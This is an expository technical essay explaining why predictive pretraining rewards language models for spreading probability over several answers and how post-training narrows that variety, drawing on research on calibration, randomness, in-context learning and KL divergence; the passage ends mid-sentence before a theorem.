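# Whether Predictive Pretraining Makes Language Models Commit to One Answer When the Data Allow Several

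## Two ways in which training data leave behaviour open

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To make a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, a developer trains a network on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many prompts have more than one good answer, and for others the training data contain no answer. In either case, the model might average the possible answers, keep several open, or settle on one.

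In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave the prompt "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" fifty times to a model that had only had predictive training and fifty times to an assistant. Haggis, pizza and apples would all be acceptable answers, and nothing in the prompt favours any of them. One system might name pizza every time, while another names it in a third of its replies and other foods in the rest. The food might also be fixed before a system's first word, or several foods might still be possible when the system reaches the name. A user who sees one reply about pizza cannot tell which of these systems wrote it.

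### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

During training, the network receives real text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that followed, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and about 4.6 for a probability of 1/100. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to lower the total penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes next-token prediction as how most modern language models learn.

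To write a response, a program runs the trained network in a loop. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) divides each turn of the loop into steps: the tokens so far produce a state inside the network, the state produces a score for every possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and that token joins the text for the next turn. The rule can be a random draw, which at a setting called temperature 1 picks each token with the probability the model gave it. The rule can also be to always take the top-scoring token. The same prompt then yields the same response every time, even if the model gave "pizza" a probability of 34% and "sushi" 33%. So a response may stay the same because of the selection rule, not because the model gave it a much higher probability than the alternatives.

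This first stage produces a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a question it is given. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. All the training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model with the same prediction loss on different text. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, usually leaving the prompts out of the loss. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 such examples, according to Lambert, and Tülu 3, an open 2024 recipe, used about a million. After this stage, the model answers a question about the capital of France by saying that it is Paris.

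Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human judgements instead of examples. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a copy of the language model saved at the start of this stage.

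Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective using the same kind of comparisons, but without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to increase the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model. RLHF and DPO together make up preference training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks whose answers a program can check. If a model is asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, its response receives a reward of 1 when the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. A checkable task can still have many right answers, since every function that passes the tests receives the same reward, however it is written. Lambert notes that many developers drop the KL penalty in long RLVR runs. They also combine and repeat these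 stages in different orders, so post-training varies considerably.

### Many answers in the data, or none

The food prompt is a many-answer case because the data contain several different continuations for the same kind of context. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, reserves the term "true ambiguity" for inputs on which classes overlap, meaning that at least two classes have a probability $P(c\mid x)$ above zero given the input $x$. The food prompt fits this definition if we substitute foods for classes. The data do determine each food's share of the continuations. If people in such contexts write about pizza 30% of the time, then 30% is the correct probability for pizza, and more text of the same sort will make the estimate more precise but won't move it to 100%.

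A no-answer case is a different kind of gap in the training data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels and is trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could label every training photograph correctly using either the animal or the background. For a cow in the desert, the animal rule gives "cow" and the background rule gives "camel", and no training photograph shows which rule is right.

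Lee and colleagues make this exact with a set of near-optimal rules, all the functions whose average loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ on the training distribution $p$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F}\mid \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}$$

Any two members of this set give nearly the same predictions on data from that distribution, so held-out photographs from the same source cannot distinguish them, and neither can another million pictures of cows on grass. But a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert can distinguish them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a setting underspecified when several features (colour, shape, scale) each allow 100% accuracy on the training set, and adds that the right choice among them depends on the task people will use the classifier for.

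The problem also arises in real data. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier that learns to spot drains can score well on those images but miss untreated patients. A language model's training data could leave a similar gap. Suppose that every request an assistant refuses in its SFT examples is both dangerous and rude. "Refuse dangerous requests" and "refuse rude requests" fit those examples equally well, but only the first rule tells the assistant to refuse a polite request for something dangerous.

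The two cases can produce the same probabilities. One model gives pizza and sushi 50% each, and a classifier gives "cow" and "camel" 50% each for the desert photograph. The food probabilities may match how often each answer appears in human writing. The photograph plainly shows a cow, so the classifier's probabilities don't match any real frequency and reflect only what the training examples left open.

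The two cases are also harder to separate in practice than in the definitions. Few web pages are likely to contain the exact food prompt, so a base model's probabilities for haggis and pizza must come from similar contexts. The data leave partly open how far a cookery blog or a school worksheet should count as "the same kind of context".

### Blends, mixtures and commitments

Suppose half the training examples for some context end in 2 and the other half end in 8. A blend is a single output between the possible answers, here 5, which never occurs in the examples. A mixture is a probability distribution that keeps the answers separate, with half the probability on 2, half on 8 and none on 5. A commitment puts nearly all the probability on one answer, such as 2.

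Haggis and pizza have no midpoint, so blending them hardly makes sense, but other features of a response, such as tone, do have midpoints. If half the example responses are curt and half are chatty, a model could write every reply in a middling tone that no example has.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. For answers with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and an even split among a hundred foods has 4.6. A split of 98% to 2% has about 0.1, and certainty has zero. Low entropy alone does not establish a commitment to one of the answers in the data, however: a model that always outputs 5 also has an entropy of zero.

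G. and Lindsey distinguish entropy over the next token from what they call semantic entropy, which is the entropy over the topics the model might be about to write about. Two responses about pizza can open with different words, so next-token entropy may be high even when the model is certain to write about pizza.

### Where a commitment can lie

Suppose a model gives pizza 30%, sushi 25%, haggis 20%, apples 15% and all other foods together 10%. If someone gives it the food prompt a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation and at temperature 1, around thirty replies will be about pizza, around twenty-five about sushi, and so on. Each reply can still keep to one food. A reply about pizza, for example, may discuss dough and ovens for three paragraphs without switching to sushi.

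The loop explains this, because once the program has drawn the word "pizza", that word becomes part of the text from which the model predicts everything after it, and text that opens by praising pizza seldom switches to another food. So the model commits to one food within each response but not across the hundred responses. A single response shows almost nothing about how the answers are spread. Even two responses that agree are weak evidence of a commitment across responses, since this model would name the same food twice in a row a little over one time in five.

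A response that names pizza can begin "One food that I find interesting is", which doesn't yet tell the reader which food will follow. The network's internal state may or may not have settled on one by then. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines early commitment in a way that can be tested. The experimenter fixes a finite list of answers, with a wording for each, and computes the probability that the model gives each answer from its current state at every point in the text. The internal state has committed early if the model's preference among the answers becomes stable before any answer is readable in the text. The definition deliberately distinguishes this state from the answer the model finally writes and from the correct answer.

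A model's definite answer is poor evidence that it had already chosen that answer internally. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only with the word DONE. The user then asks for the number, and the model answers 7. The model's state after DONE depends only on the instruction and that one word, so it is the same in every run. If one run ends in 7 and another in 3, the model cannot have settled on either number by the time it replied DONE. The later question adds tokens that produce a new state, and the answer comes from that state.

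This argument rules out only a choice that differs from run to run. The state that all runs share could already make 7 almost certain, in which case nearly every run would answer 7. The same reasoning applies to the food prompt. All hundred runs are in the same state before the first token, so if they name different foods, that state did not commit the model to a single food. If all hundred name pizza, the state does lead to pizza, but researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether it already holds some representation of pizza that steers the words to come. Once the runs have begun to write, their states differ, and one run may be committed to haggis while another could still name any of several foods.

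Training data can also leave open which rule a network learns. Suppose two developers train classifiers on the same photographs of cows and camels, from different random starting weights, and one network learns to label by the animal while the other learns to label by the background. Given a cow in a desert, the first always answers "cow" and the second always answers "camel". Each network's commitment is already in its weights before anyone shows it such a picture. Querying one network repeatedly would not reveal that the photographs also allowed the other rule. To find that out, someone has to train again from different starting weights, or know the other rule and test the network on a picture where the two rules give different labels. Lee and colleagues argue that a learner in this position has no good reason to favour either rule and should spread its belief over every rule that fits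 the data.

A network can settle on one rule and still give different answers to the same question. "Name pizza 30% of the time and sushi 25%" is as definite a rule as "always name pizza", but a network whose weights firmly encode the first rule will keep varying its answers.

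## Why the prediction loss rewards a mixture of answers

When people write about pizza 30% of the time and sushi 25% of the time, the prediction loss favours a model that does the same. A case with only two answers is enough to see why. Suppose a context occurs many times in the training data, and the text continues with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Nothing in the context tells the occurrences apart, so the model has to give A the same probability $q$ in all of them. Its average penalty is

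$$L(q)=-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q)$$

The average loss is 0.673 nats at $q=0.6$ and higher at every other value of $q$. An even split gives 0.693. A model that puts 99% on A has a loss of only 0.01 nats when A follows but 4.6 when B follows, for an average of 1.848. With 100% on A, a single B would make the loss infinite.

The training updates move $q$ towards the same point. Each A in the data raises the model's score for A relative to B by an amount proportional to $1-q$, and each B lowers it by an amount proportional to $q$. At $q=0.99$, the average upward push from the As is $0.6\times0.01=0.006$ and the average downward push from the Bs is $0.4\times0.99=0.396$, so $q$ falls. The pushes cancel when $0.6(1-q)=0.4q$, which is at $q=0.6$.

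The reward for a mixture depends on the logarithm in the loss. If a model instead earned a point for each correct guess, its best strategy would be to always guess A, which would be right 60% of the time. Drawing A and B in their true proportions would be right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$).

### The general result

For any context, let $p$ be the distribution of continuations in the data and $q$ the model's distribution. The expected penalty, or cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

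$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, the extra expected loss from predicting with $q$ when the data follow $p$. It is never negative, because substituting $u=q(y)/p(y)$ into $\log u\le u-1$ and averaging over $p$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\ge 1-\sum_y q(y)=0$. Equality holds only at $u=1$, so the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ everywhere. The model with the lowest expected loss therefore reproduces the data's distribution.

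*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves the same identity for whole sequences of tokens. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies next-token prediction to jets of particles, calls the entropy term the irreducible loss. In the example with A and B, the irreducible loss is 0.673 nats. A model could do better only if the context contained a clue about which continuation was coming.

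Matching each next token is also enough to match whole texts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) writes the divergence between two distributions over texts as a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. If every term is zero, the model's texts have the same distribution as the texts in the data. If half the replies in the data are curt and half are chatty, an ideal predictor produces them in the same proportions and uses a tone in between only as often as people in the data do.

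### Squared error and the average answer

Many systems that predict numbers or movements use a different loss, the squared distance between the prediction and the observed value. Take data in which half the examples end in 2 and half in 8. A prediction of 5 is off by 3 every time and costs 9. A prediction of 2 costs nothing half the time and 36 the other half, for an average of 18. In general, for any single prediction $c$,

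$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-c)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(y)+\big(\mathbb{E}[y]-c\big)^2$$

so the best prediction is the mean, whether or not anything in the data lies near it. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) divides the remaining variance into the spread within each group of similar actions and the spread between the groups' averages. In the example with 2 and 8, the remaining loss of 9 all comes from the gap between the two answers.

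If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean steering angle points straight at it. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested a similar case with a robot that had to push a block past an obstacle to a target. Half of the 100 training demonstrations went left and half went right. A controller trained with squared error to copy the demonstrated movements pushed the block into the obstacle. A second controller, which chose movements using a learned estimate of distance to the goal, pushed the block around it.

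Minimising the prediction loss is the same as minimising squared error when a model has to express its prediction as a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$, centred on $c$. This is because the negative logarithm of the probability density it gives to $y$ is $(y-c)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes such a model, which learns to drive a racing car from experts who steer to either side of an obstacle. It drives into the obstacle because a single bell curve cannot have a peak on each side.

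A language model has no such restriction at a single step, because it gives every token its own probability. The token "5" never followed this context, so the loss penalizes probability on it as much as probability on any other token that never did, even though 5 lies between 2 and 8.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) tested this averaging in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on prompts made of $(x, y)$ pairs. Each prompt came from a hidden linear function $y=w^\top x$ with ten weights, and the network had to predict $y$ for a new $x$ from the examples in the prompt. The first weight was +3 in half the functions and −3 in the other half, and the other nine were random. Training used squared error, so the ideal output was the posterior mean, the average of the possible answers weighted by their probability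 given the prompt.

The experimenters collected the network's predictions on twenty test inputs and solved for the weights to find out which function it was using. Before any examples, the implied first weight was about 0, a value that no training function had. It moved to +3 or −3 as examples arrived. In other prompts, the experimenters set the first coordinate of every $x$ to zero, so the examples contained no information about the weight's sign. The implied weight then stayed near 0 however many examples the network received. When they trained another network with a first weight of +3 in two thirds of the functions, the implied weight on an uninformative prompt was about 1, which matches the posterior mean, $\tfrac23\times3+\tfrac13\times(-3)=1$.

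The transformer's output changed with the evidence almost exactly as the ideal calculation does, and it blended the answers because the loss allows only one number as the output, not because transformers naturally handle several answers this way. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained transformers to produce samples from the whole posterior distribution instead of its mean, and found the samples similar in quality to those of standard statistical methods. The regression experiments, however, used small networks trained from scratch on artificial data. Panwar and colleagues leave open how well the account applies to large language models, noting that the order of examples in a prompt affects those models although it should make no difference to an ideal predictor on these regression tasks.

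### Averaging over hidden explanations

A context may have several continuations because it leaves something unsaid, such as who wrote it or for whom. If $z$ stands for that hidden explanation, the ideal prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Each explanation contributes its own prediction, in proportion to how probable the text so far makes it.

Suppose a story has a 70% chance of being by a British author and a 30% chance of being by an American. British authors write "colour" 98% of the time and Americans 2% of the time. When the next word is one of the two spellings, the probability of "colour" that minimizes the expected loss is $0.7\times0.98+0.3\times0.02=0.692$, which leaves 0.308 for "color". This is a weighted average of the two groups' probabilities, so a spelling halfway between the two gets no probability.

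Once the program has drawn "colour", the probability that the author is British rises by Bayes' rule to $0.686/0.692$, or about 99%. At the next such word, the model gives about 97% to "favourite" over "favorite". One draw has nearly settled the spelling for the rest of that response, but a new response starts again from 70% and 30%.

Panwar and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for squared error. With two families of functions, the ideal output for a prompt $P$ is

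$$M(P)=\beta_1M_1(P)+\beta_2M_2(P),\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\alpha_i\,p_i(P)}{\alpha_1p_1(P)+\alpha_2p_2(P)}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the family's share of the training data, $p_i(P)$ is the probability density of the prompt under that family, and $M_i(P)$ is the best prediction if that family were known to be the right one. The $\beta_i$ are the same kind of weights as $p(z\mid x)$. But here they multiply the answers themselves, so equal weights on +3 and −3 give 0. A model trained with cross-entropy would put half its probability on each.

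*Learning Source Structure* (2026) traces this view of prediction to Xie and colleagues (2022), who treated pretraining data as a mixture of latent concepts and learning from a prompt as inferring which concept produced the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, showed that a perfectly pretrained model performs Bayesian model averaging, which is the weighted sum above. But the sum is an identity of probability theory, so it holds whatever happens inside the network. A model can make the right predictions about spelling without any internal variable for the author's nationality. Panwar and colleagues similarly argue against the idea that a model first recognises its task and then solves it, since the formula needs no separate recognition step.

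### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence changes when its arguments trade places. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over the data and is the part of the prediction loss that training can reduce. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

With A at 60% and B at 40% in the data, they compare as follows, in nats:

| Model's probability of A | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
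|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.105 | 0.092 |
| 99% | 1.175 | 0.459 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.511 |

If a model never produces B, forward KL is infinite, because B occurs in the data. Reverse KL is moderate, because it averages only over what the model produces. It becomes infinite when the model produces something that never occurs in the data. For this reason, people call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of a distribution.

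The labels can mislead because both divergences are zero at the 60/40 mixture. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives exact formulas for distributions with two separate modes, and each divergence is zero when the model has the right shares and the right content within each mode. Neither divergence therefore favors committing to one answer if the model can match the data. The two favor different distributions when the model cannot match it.

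Ke and colleagues built a small example of that situation. An expert chooses actions $a$ and $b$ equally often and never chooses $c$. The learner may use only one of three policies: always $a$, always $b$, or a random policy M that gives equal chances to $a$ and $b$ and the rest to $c$. Suppose M takes $c$ 80% of the time, and $a$ and $b$ 10% each. Forward KL is then $\log(0.5/0.1)=1.61$ nats for M, but infinite for always choosing $a$, because that policy gives zero probability to $b$. Reverse KL is infinite for M, because the expert never takes $c$, and 0.69 nats for always choosing $a$. Ke and colleagues computed the divergences for every policy in the set and found that minimizing forward KL selects M, while minimizing reverse KL selects a single action.

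Lambert warns that the usual intuition about mode-covering and mode-seeking assumes a model with one peak, whereas a pretrained language model has many. This matters for post-training because RLHF with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL. Using a reverse KL doesn't by itself make a model commit to one answer across responses; much depends on the target distribution that the reward creates.

Minimizing forward KL can also make a model commit to one answer when the training data contain only one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan consider a model that has an old behaviour and then trains only on examples of a new one. Keeping a share $\beta$ for the old behaviour adds $-\log(1-\beta)$ to the loss, which is 0.51 nats for a share of 40%, so the optimum is $\beta=0$. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples show the old behaviour, the optimum becomes $\beta=\lambda$. Supervised fine-tuning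 uses the same loss as pretraining, so it can remove a mixture that pretraining created if the fine-tuning examples always answer in one way.

### Where the argument can fail

The derivation describes the best possible model under the expected loss. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a real model needs enough training data, a sufficiently expressive network and effective optimisation to approach it.

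The data condition is hard to meet because developers train on a finite collection of text, in which most long contexts occur only once. For such a context, a network gets the lowest training loss by putting 100% probability on the one token that followed. A network that memorised its training set would therefore commit to one answer in all these contexts. Networks predict mixtures because they use the same weights for many similar contexts and cannot, or at least do not, fit each one separately.

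Limited capacity affected the results of the regression experiments. Panwar and colleagues tested a transformer on functions built from random cosine waves, and it did well when the inputs had one or four dimensions. With ten dimensions, it did much worse than the ideal predictor and hardly improved after about fifteen examples.

Optimisation failed in another of their experiments. They trained a network on an even mix of dense linear functions, in which every weight affected the output, and sparse ones, in which only three did. At first the network treated every prompt as dense, although half were sparse. The researchers suspected that the dense functions dominated the loss because their outputs were larger. When they rescaled the outputs, or made 87% of the prompts sparse, the network learned both kinds. Cross-entropy does not grow with the size of a number in the text, so this exact failure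 may not occur in a language model, but uncommon kinds of text also contribute little to its total loss.

A low average loss can hide such failures. If a model puts 99% on A in a 60/40 context that makes up one millionth of the data, the mistake adds about 0.0000012 nats to its average loss per token. *Learning Source Structure* therefore warns against inferring Bayesian behaviour from a low average loss.

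The loss is averaged only over text drawn from the data, so contexts that never occur there have no effect on it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested transformers on such contexts, and Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment. Each network was trained on a fixed set of linear functions and then tested on new ones. The training loss is lowest when a network predicts as if every prompt comes from the fixed set. Networks trained on up to 64 functions behaved that way. Those trained on 4,096 or more behaved as if any function could occur, which worked better on new functions but was not optimal for their training data. Networks trained on intermediate numbers of functions matched neither pattern, and some of them handled new functions well partway through training but later lost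 the ability.

The cow and camel example from Lee and colleagues is a harder case. A model assigns probability to both British and American spellings because both appear in the training data, and committing to either raises its loss whenever the other appears. But if the training data contain no cows in the desert, a network that labels one "cow" with 99% confidence can have exactly the same training loss as one that splits its probability evenly.

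## What base models do when several answers fit

A request for a random number has many acceptable answers, and it implies how often each should appear. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked language models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 usable replies from each model. They tested two base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and four assistants built on each. Three of the assistants came from successive stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after the final reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct.

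Of the models, the base models spread their answers most evenly, though clearly less evenly than a true random number generator. The assistants were roughly ten or more times further from even than the base models, on a measure that compares how often each number appears with how often it would in an even spread. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

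That preference may reflect accurate prediction. People who try to name a random number also favour 7, and the prediction loss rewards a model for matching what people write rather than for following an instruction to choose uniformly. A base model that reproduced its training data perfectly could therefore still fail this test, because West and Potts measured the distance from the distribution specified in the prompt, which may differ from the one in the data.

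They also checked whether the assistants were just more confident versions of the base model. Raising the temperature above 1 flattens a model's probabilities, so for the 8-billion-weight models they raised it until each assistant's next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The assistants' numbers were still less evenly spread than the base model's, and much of the extra randomness went into text other than a number from 0 to 10.

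When the prompt asked for ten random numbers in one reply, every model used the numbers more evenly, and at 70 billion weights the three Tülu assistants were more even than the base model. The assistants did this partly by avoiding repeats. The most common number of repeats in a sequence was three for the base models, as it is for a true random generator, but zero for every assistant. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of ten such numbers has no repeats. The assistants' variety therefore came from covering the range within one response, and their answers still varied little across separate responses.

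### Games and poems

Being predictable can be a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities. In every round, the program played the move that beats the model's most probable one. They also ran a version of hide and seek in which the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

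| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

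The base model did best in every column but still lost heavily at rock-paper-scissors. Its favourite move typically had a probability of about 50%, compared with 33% under even play. In hide and seek, the program found the larger base model 24.5% of the time, whereas it would find a player who chose evenly among the places 14.3% of the time. The base models therefore varied their choices, but unevenly. In some rounds, Llama-Instruct at 70 billion weights gave one move almost all the probability.

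For the creative task, people compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-weight base model and two of the assistants, with five poems per model on each of four topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but the preferred poem on only one and the most pleasant on none. Four topics are few, and originality is not the same as variety across responses. The printed poems show variety more directly. All five poems about sleep from one assistant began with "Softly", and five about coffee used only two opening lines, whereas the base model's five coffee poems all opened differently.

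### Prompts whose examples point to different tasks

A prompt can also supply several fitting answers. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts containing 80 solved additions in random order, with 20 sums given in digits and 20 each in English, French and Spanish words. Each prompt ended with a new addition, such as 91 + 83, and the experimenters measured the probability the model gave to each form of the answer.

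In one such prompt, the four correct answers received 52%, 13%, 11% and 22% of the probability, although each form made up a quarter of the examples. Xiong and colleagues ran 100 prompts for each of four sets of tasks on Llama-3 70B, Qwen-1.5 72B and an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5. In every set, each model typically gave noticeable probability to at least two tasks. The probabilities did not closely match the mix of examples, and they were skewed differently in each model. On the additions, Llama gave the most probability to digits and Qwen to English words, while GPT-3.5 did not strongly favour any form. But when the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or write the country in capital letters, GPT-3.5 gave the capital city much more probability than the other answers. Difficulty also affected the probabilities, since all three models gave almost none to answers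 that required the last letter of a word.

Small models trained for such experiments matched the share of examples supporting each answer much more closely. Xiong and colleagues trained a transformer with about 86 million weights on prompts that each contained examples of a single task, such as copying the second of eight characters. They then tested it on prompts that mixed examples of two tasks. When half the examples came from each task, the model gave each task's answer about half the probability, and these probabilities changed roughly in line with the proportion of examples.

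The prediction loss does not explain this result by itself, because no training prompt mixed two tasks. Averaging over hidden explanations could instead have made the model commit to one task. Suppose a predictor treats the whole prompt as coming from one task, with a 1% chance that each example follows the other task by mistake. Given eleven examples of task A and nine of task B, the odds in favour of A are $(0.99/0.01)^{2}$, or about 9,800 to 1, so it would answer with A almost every time. A second predictor, based on the assumption that the task is drawn afresh for every line, would give A a probability of about 55%. The trained model behaved more like the second predictor, although its training data more closely resembled the single-task prompts assumed in the first.

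In tests on Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the larger models matched the example shares more closely, but this pattern doesn't hold for all kinds of randomness. West and Potts found that when models were asked for a single number, the answers from the 70-billion-weight models were less evenly spread than those from the smaller ones. The gap between evidence and output also seems to be common. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that even 100 examples of coin flips did not bring models all the way to the stated bias.

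A language model can give probability to several tasks' answers when its internal state combines those tasks. Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B. A task vector is a list of numbers in the network's internal state that encodes which task it is doing. For prompts with equal numbers of examples from several tasks, the vector lay roughly midway between the vectors for the separate tasks. When they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into the network, it gave probability to both tasks' answers. It also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with real mixed examples, so averaging explains only part of what the network does.

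As with pizza and sushi, the mixture usually disappears after the first token. Once the program has drawn the beginning of a French number, the model continues in French. Xiong and colleagues call this change "generation collapse".

Examples can also leave the task open when every example fits two rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* posed this problem for training photographs, but it can also arise within a single prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on labelled texts in which two features predicted the labels equally well. For instance, if all the positive reviews also had a certain punctuation mark, a new positive review without that mark could show which feature the model was using. The models strongly preferred sentiment to punctuation. Instructions and more meaningful label words shifted some preferences,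 but strong preferences were hard to overcome.

An ideal predictor would also give one rule a higher probability. The examples support both rules equally, so its probabilities would depend on how often each kind of labelling occurs in its training data, and people surely sort reviews by sentiment more often than by punctuation. A model that leans strongly towards sentiment may therefore be giving both rules reasonable, though very unequal, probabilities. We cannot tell from the experiment whether those probabilities are right, because nobody knows the true frequencies.

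Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for competition between tasks inside an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) whose outputs translate into words related to the task, such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital. Ambiguous examples could activate a competing task, such as naming a product's country instead of its maker, and weaken the signal for the intended one. Replacing these heads' outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts corrected some failures. The model can evidently carry signals for two tasks at once, even when its answer fits only one.

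### Confidence before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, and that post-training made the match considerably worse. Each of these questions has one right answer, so the probabilities express the model's uncertainty about which answer is correct. Good calibration on them does not show that a model reproduces the variety of answers to an open question.

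Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested that variety in newer models in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They compared base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with the assistants built on them, using conversations from Reddit, from users of AI assistants and from people working on tasks together. For each model, they computed the average penalty per token on what the human speaker wrote next and on continuations the model generated itself. The second average estimates the model's entropy.

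If a model's distribution equals the human one, its average penalty on its own text (its entropy) equals its average penalty on human text (its loss). In the earlier 60/40 example, the model that puts 99% on A has an entropy of only 0.056 nats but a loss of 1.848 nats. Kang and colleagues found that the two averages were nearly equal for the base models. The assistants' penalties were very low on their own text and much higher on human text, as in the overconfident example.

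Equal average entropy and loss don't prove that the model's distribution matches the data's. A model that gives A and B 50% each has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and its loss on the 60/40 data is also 0.693. The test detects a model that commits too strongly but can miss one whose answers are too evenly spread. The averages also cover many conversations, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

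### Too little variety, or too much

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two separate responses to the same prompt agree, which was a little over one in five in the food example. For a distribution $p$, this collision probability is

$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2$$

They divide the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio of 2 means that the model's responses coincide twice as often as they should. They call this mode collapse. A ratio below 1 means that the model is over-dispersed, or more varied than its target. For long responses, which almost never match word for word, they replace exact agreement with a similarity score $k$ between 0 and 1 and average it over pairs of responses to get $C_k$.

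Their theorem limits how wrong a model's variety can be when its prediction loss is close to the minimum:

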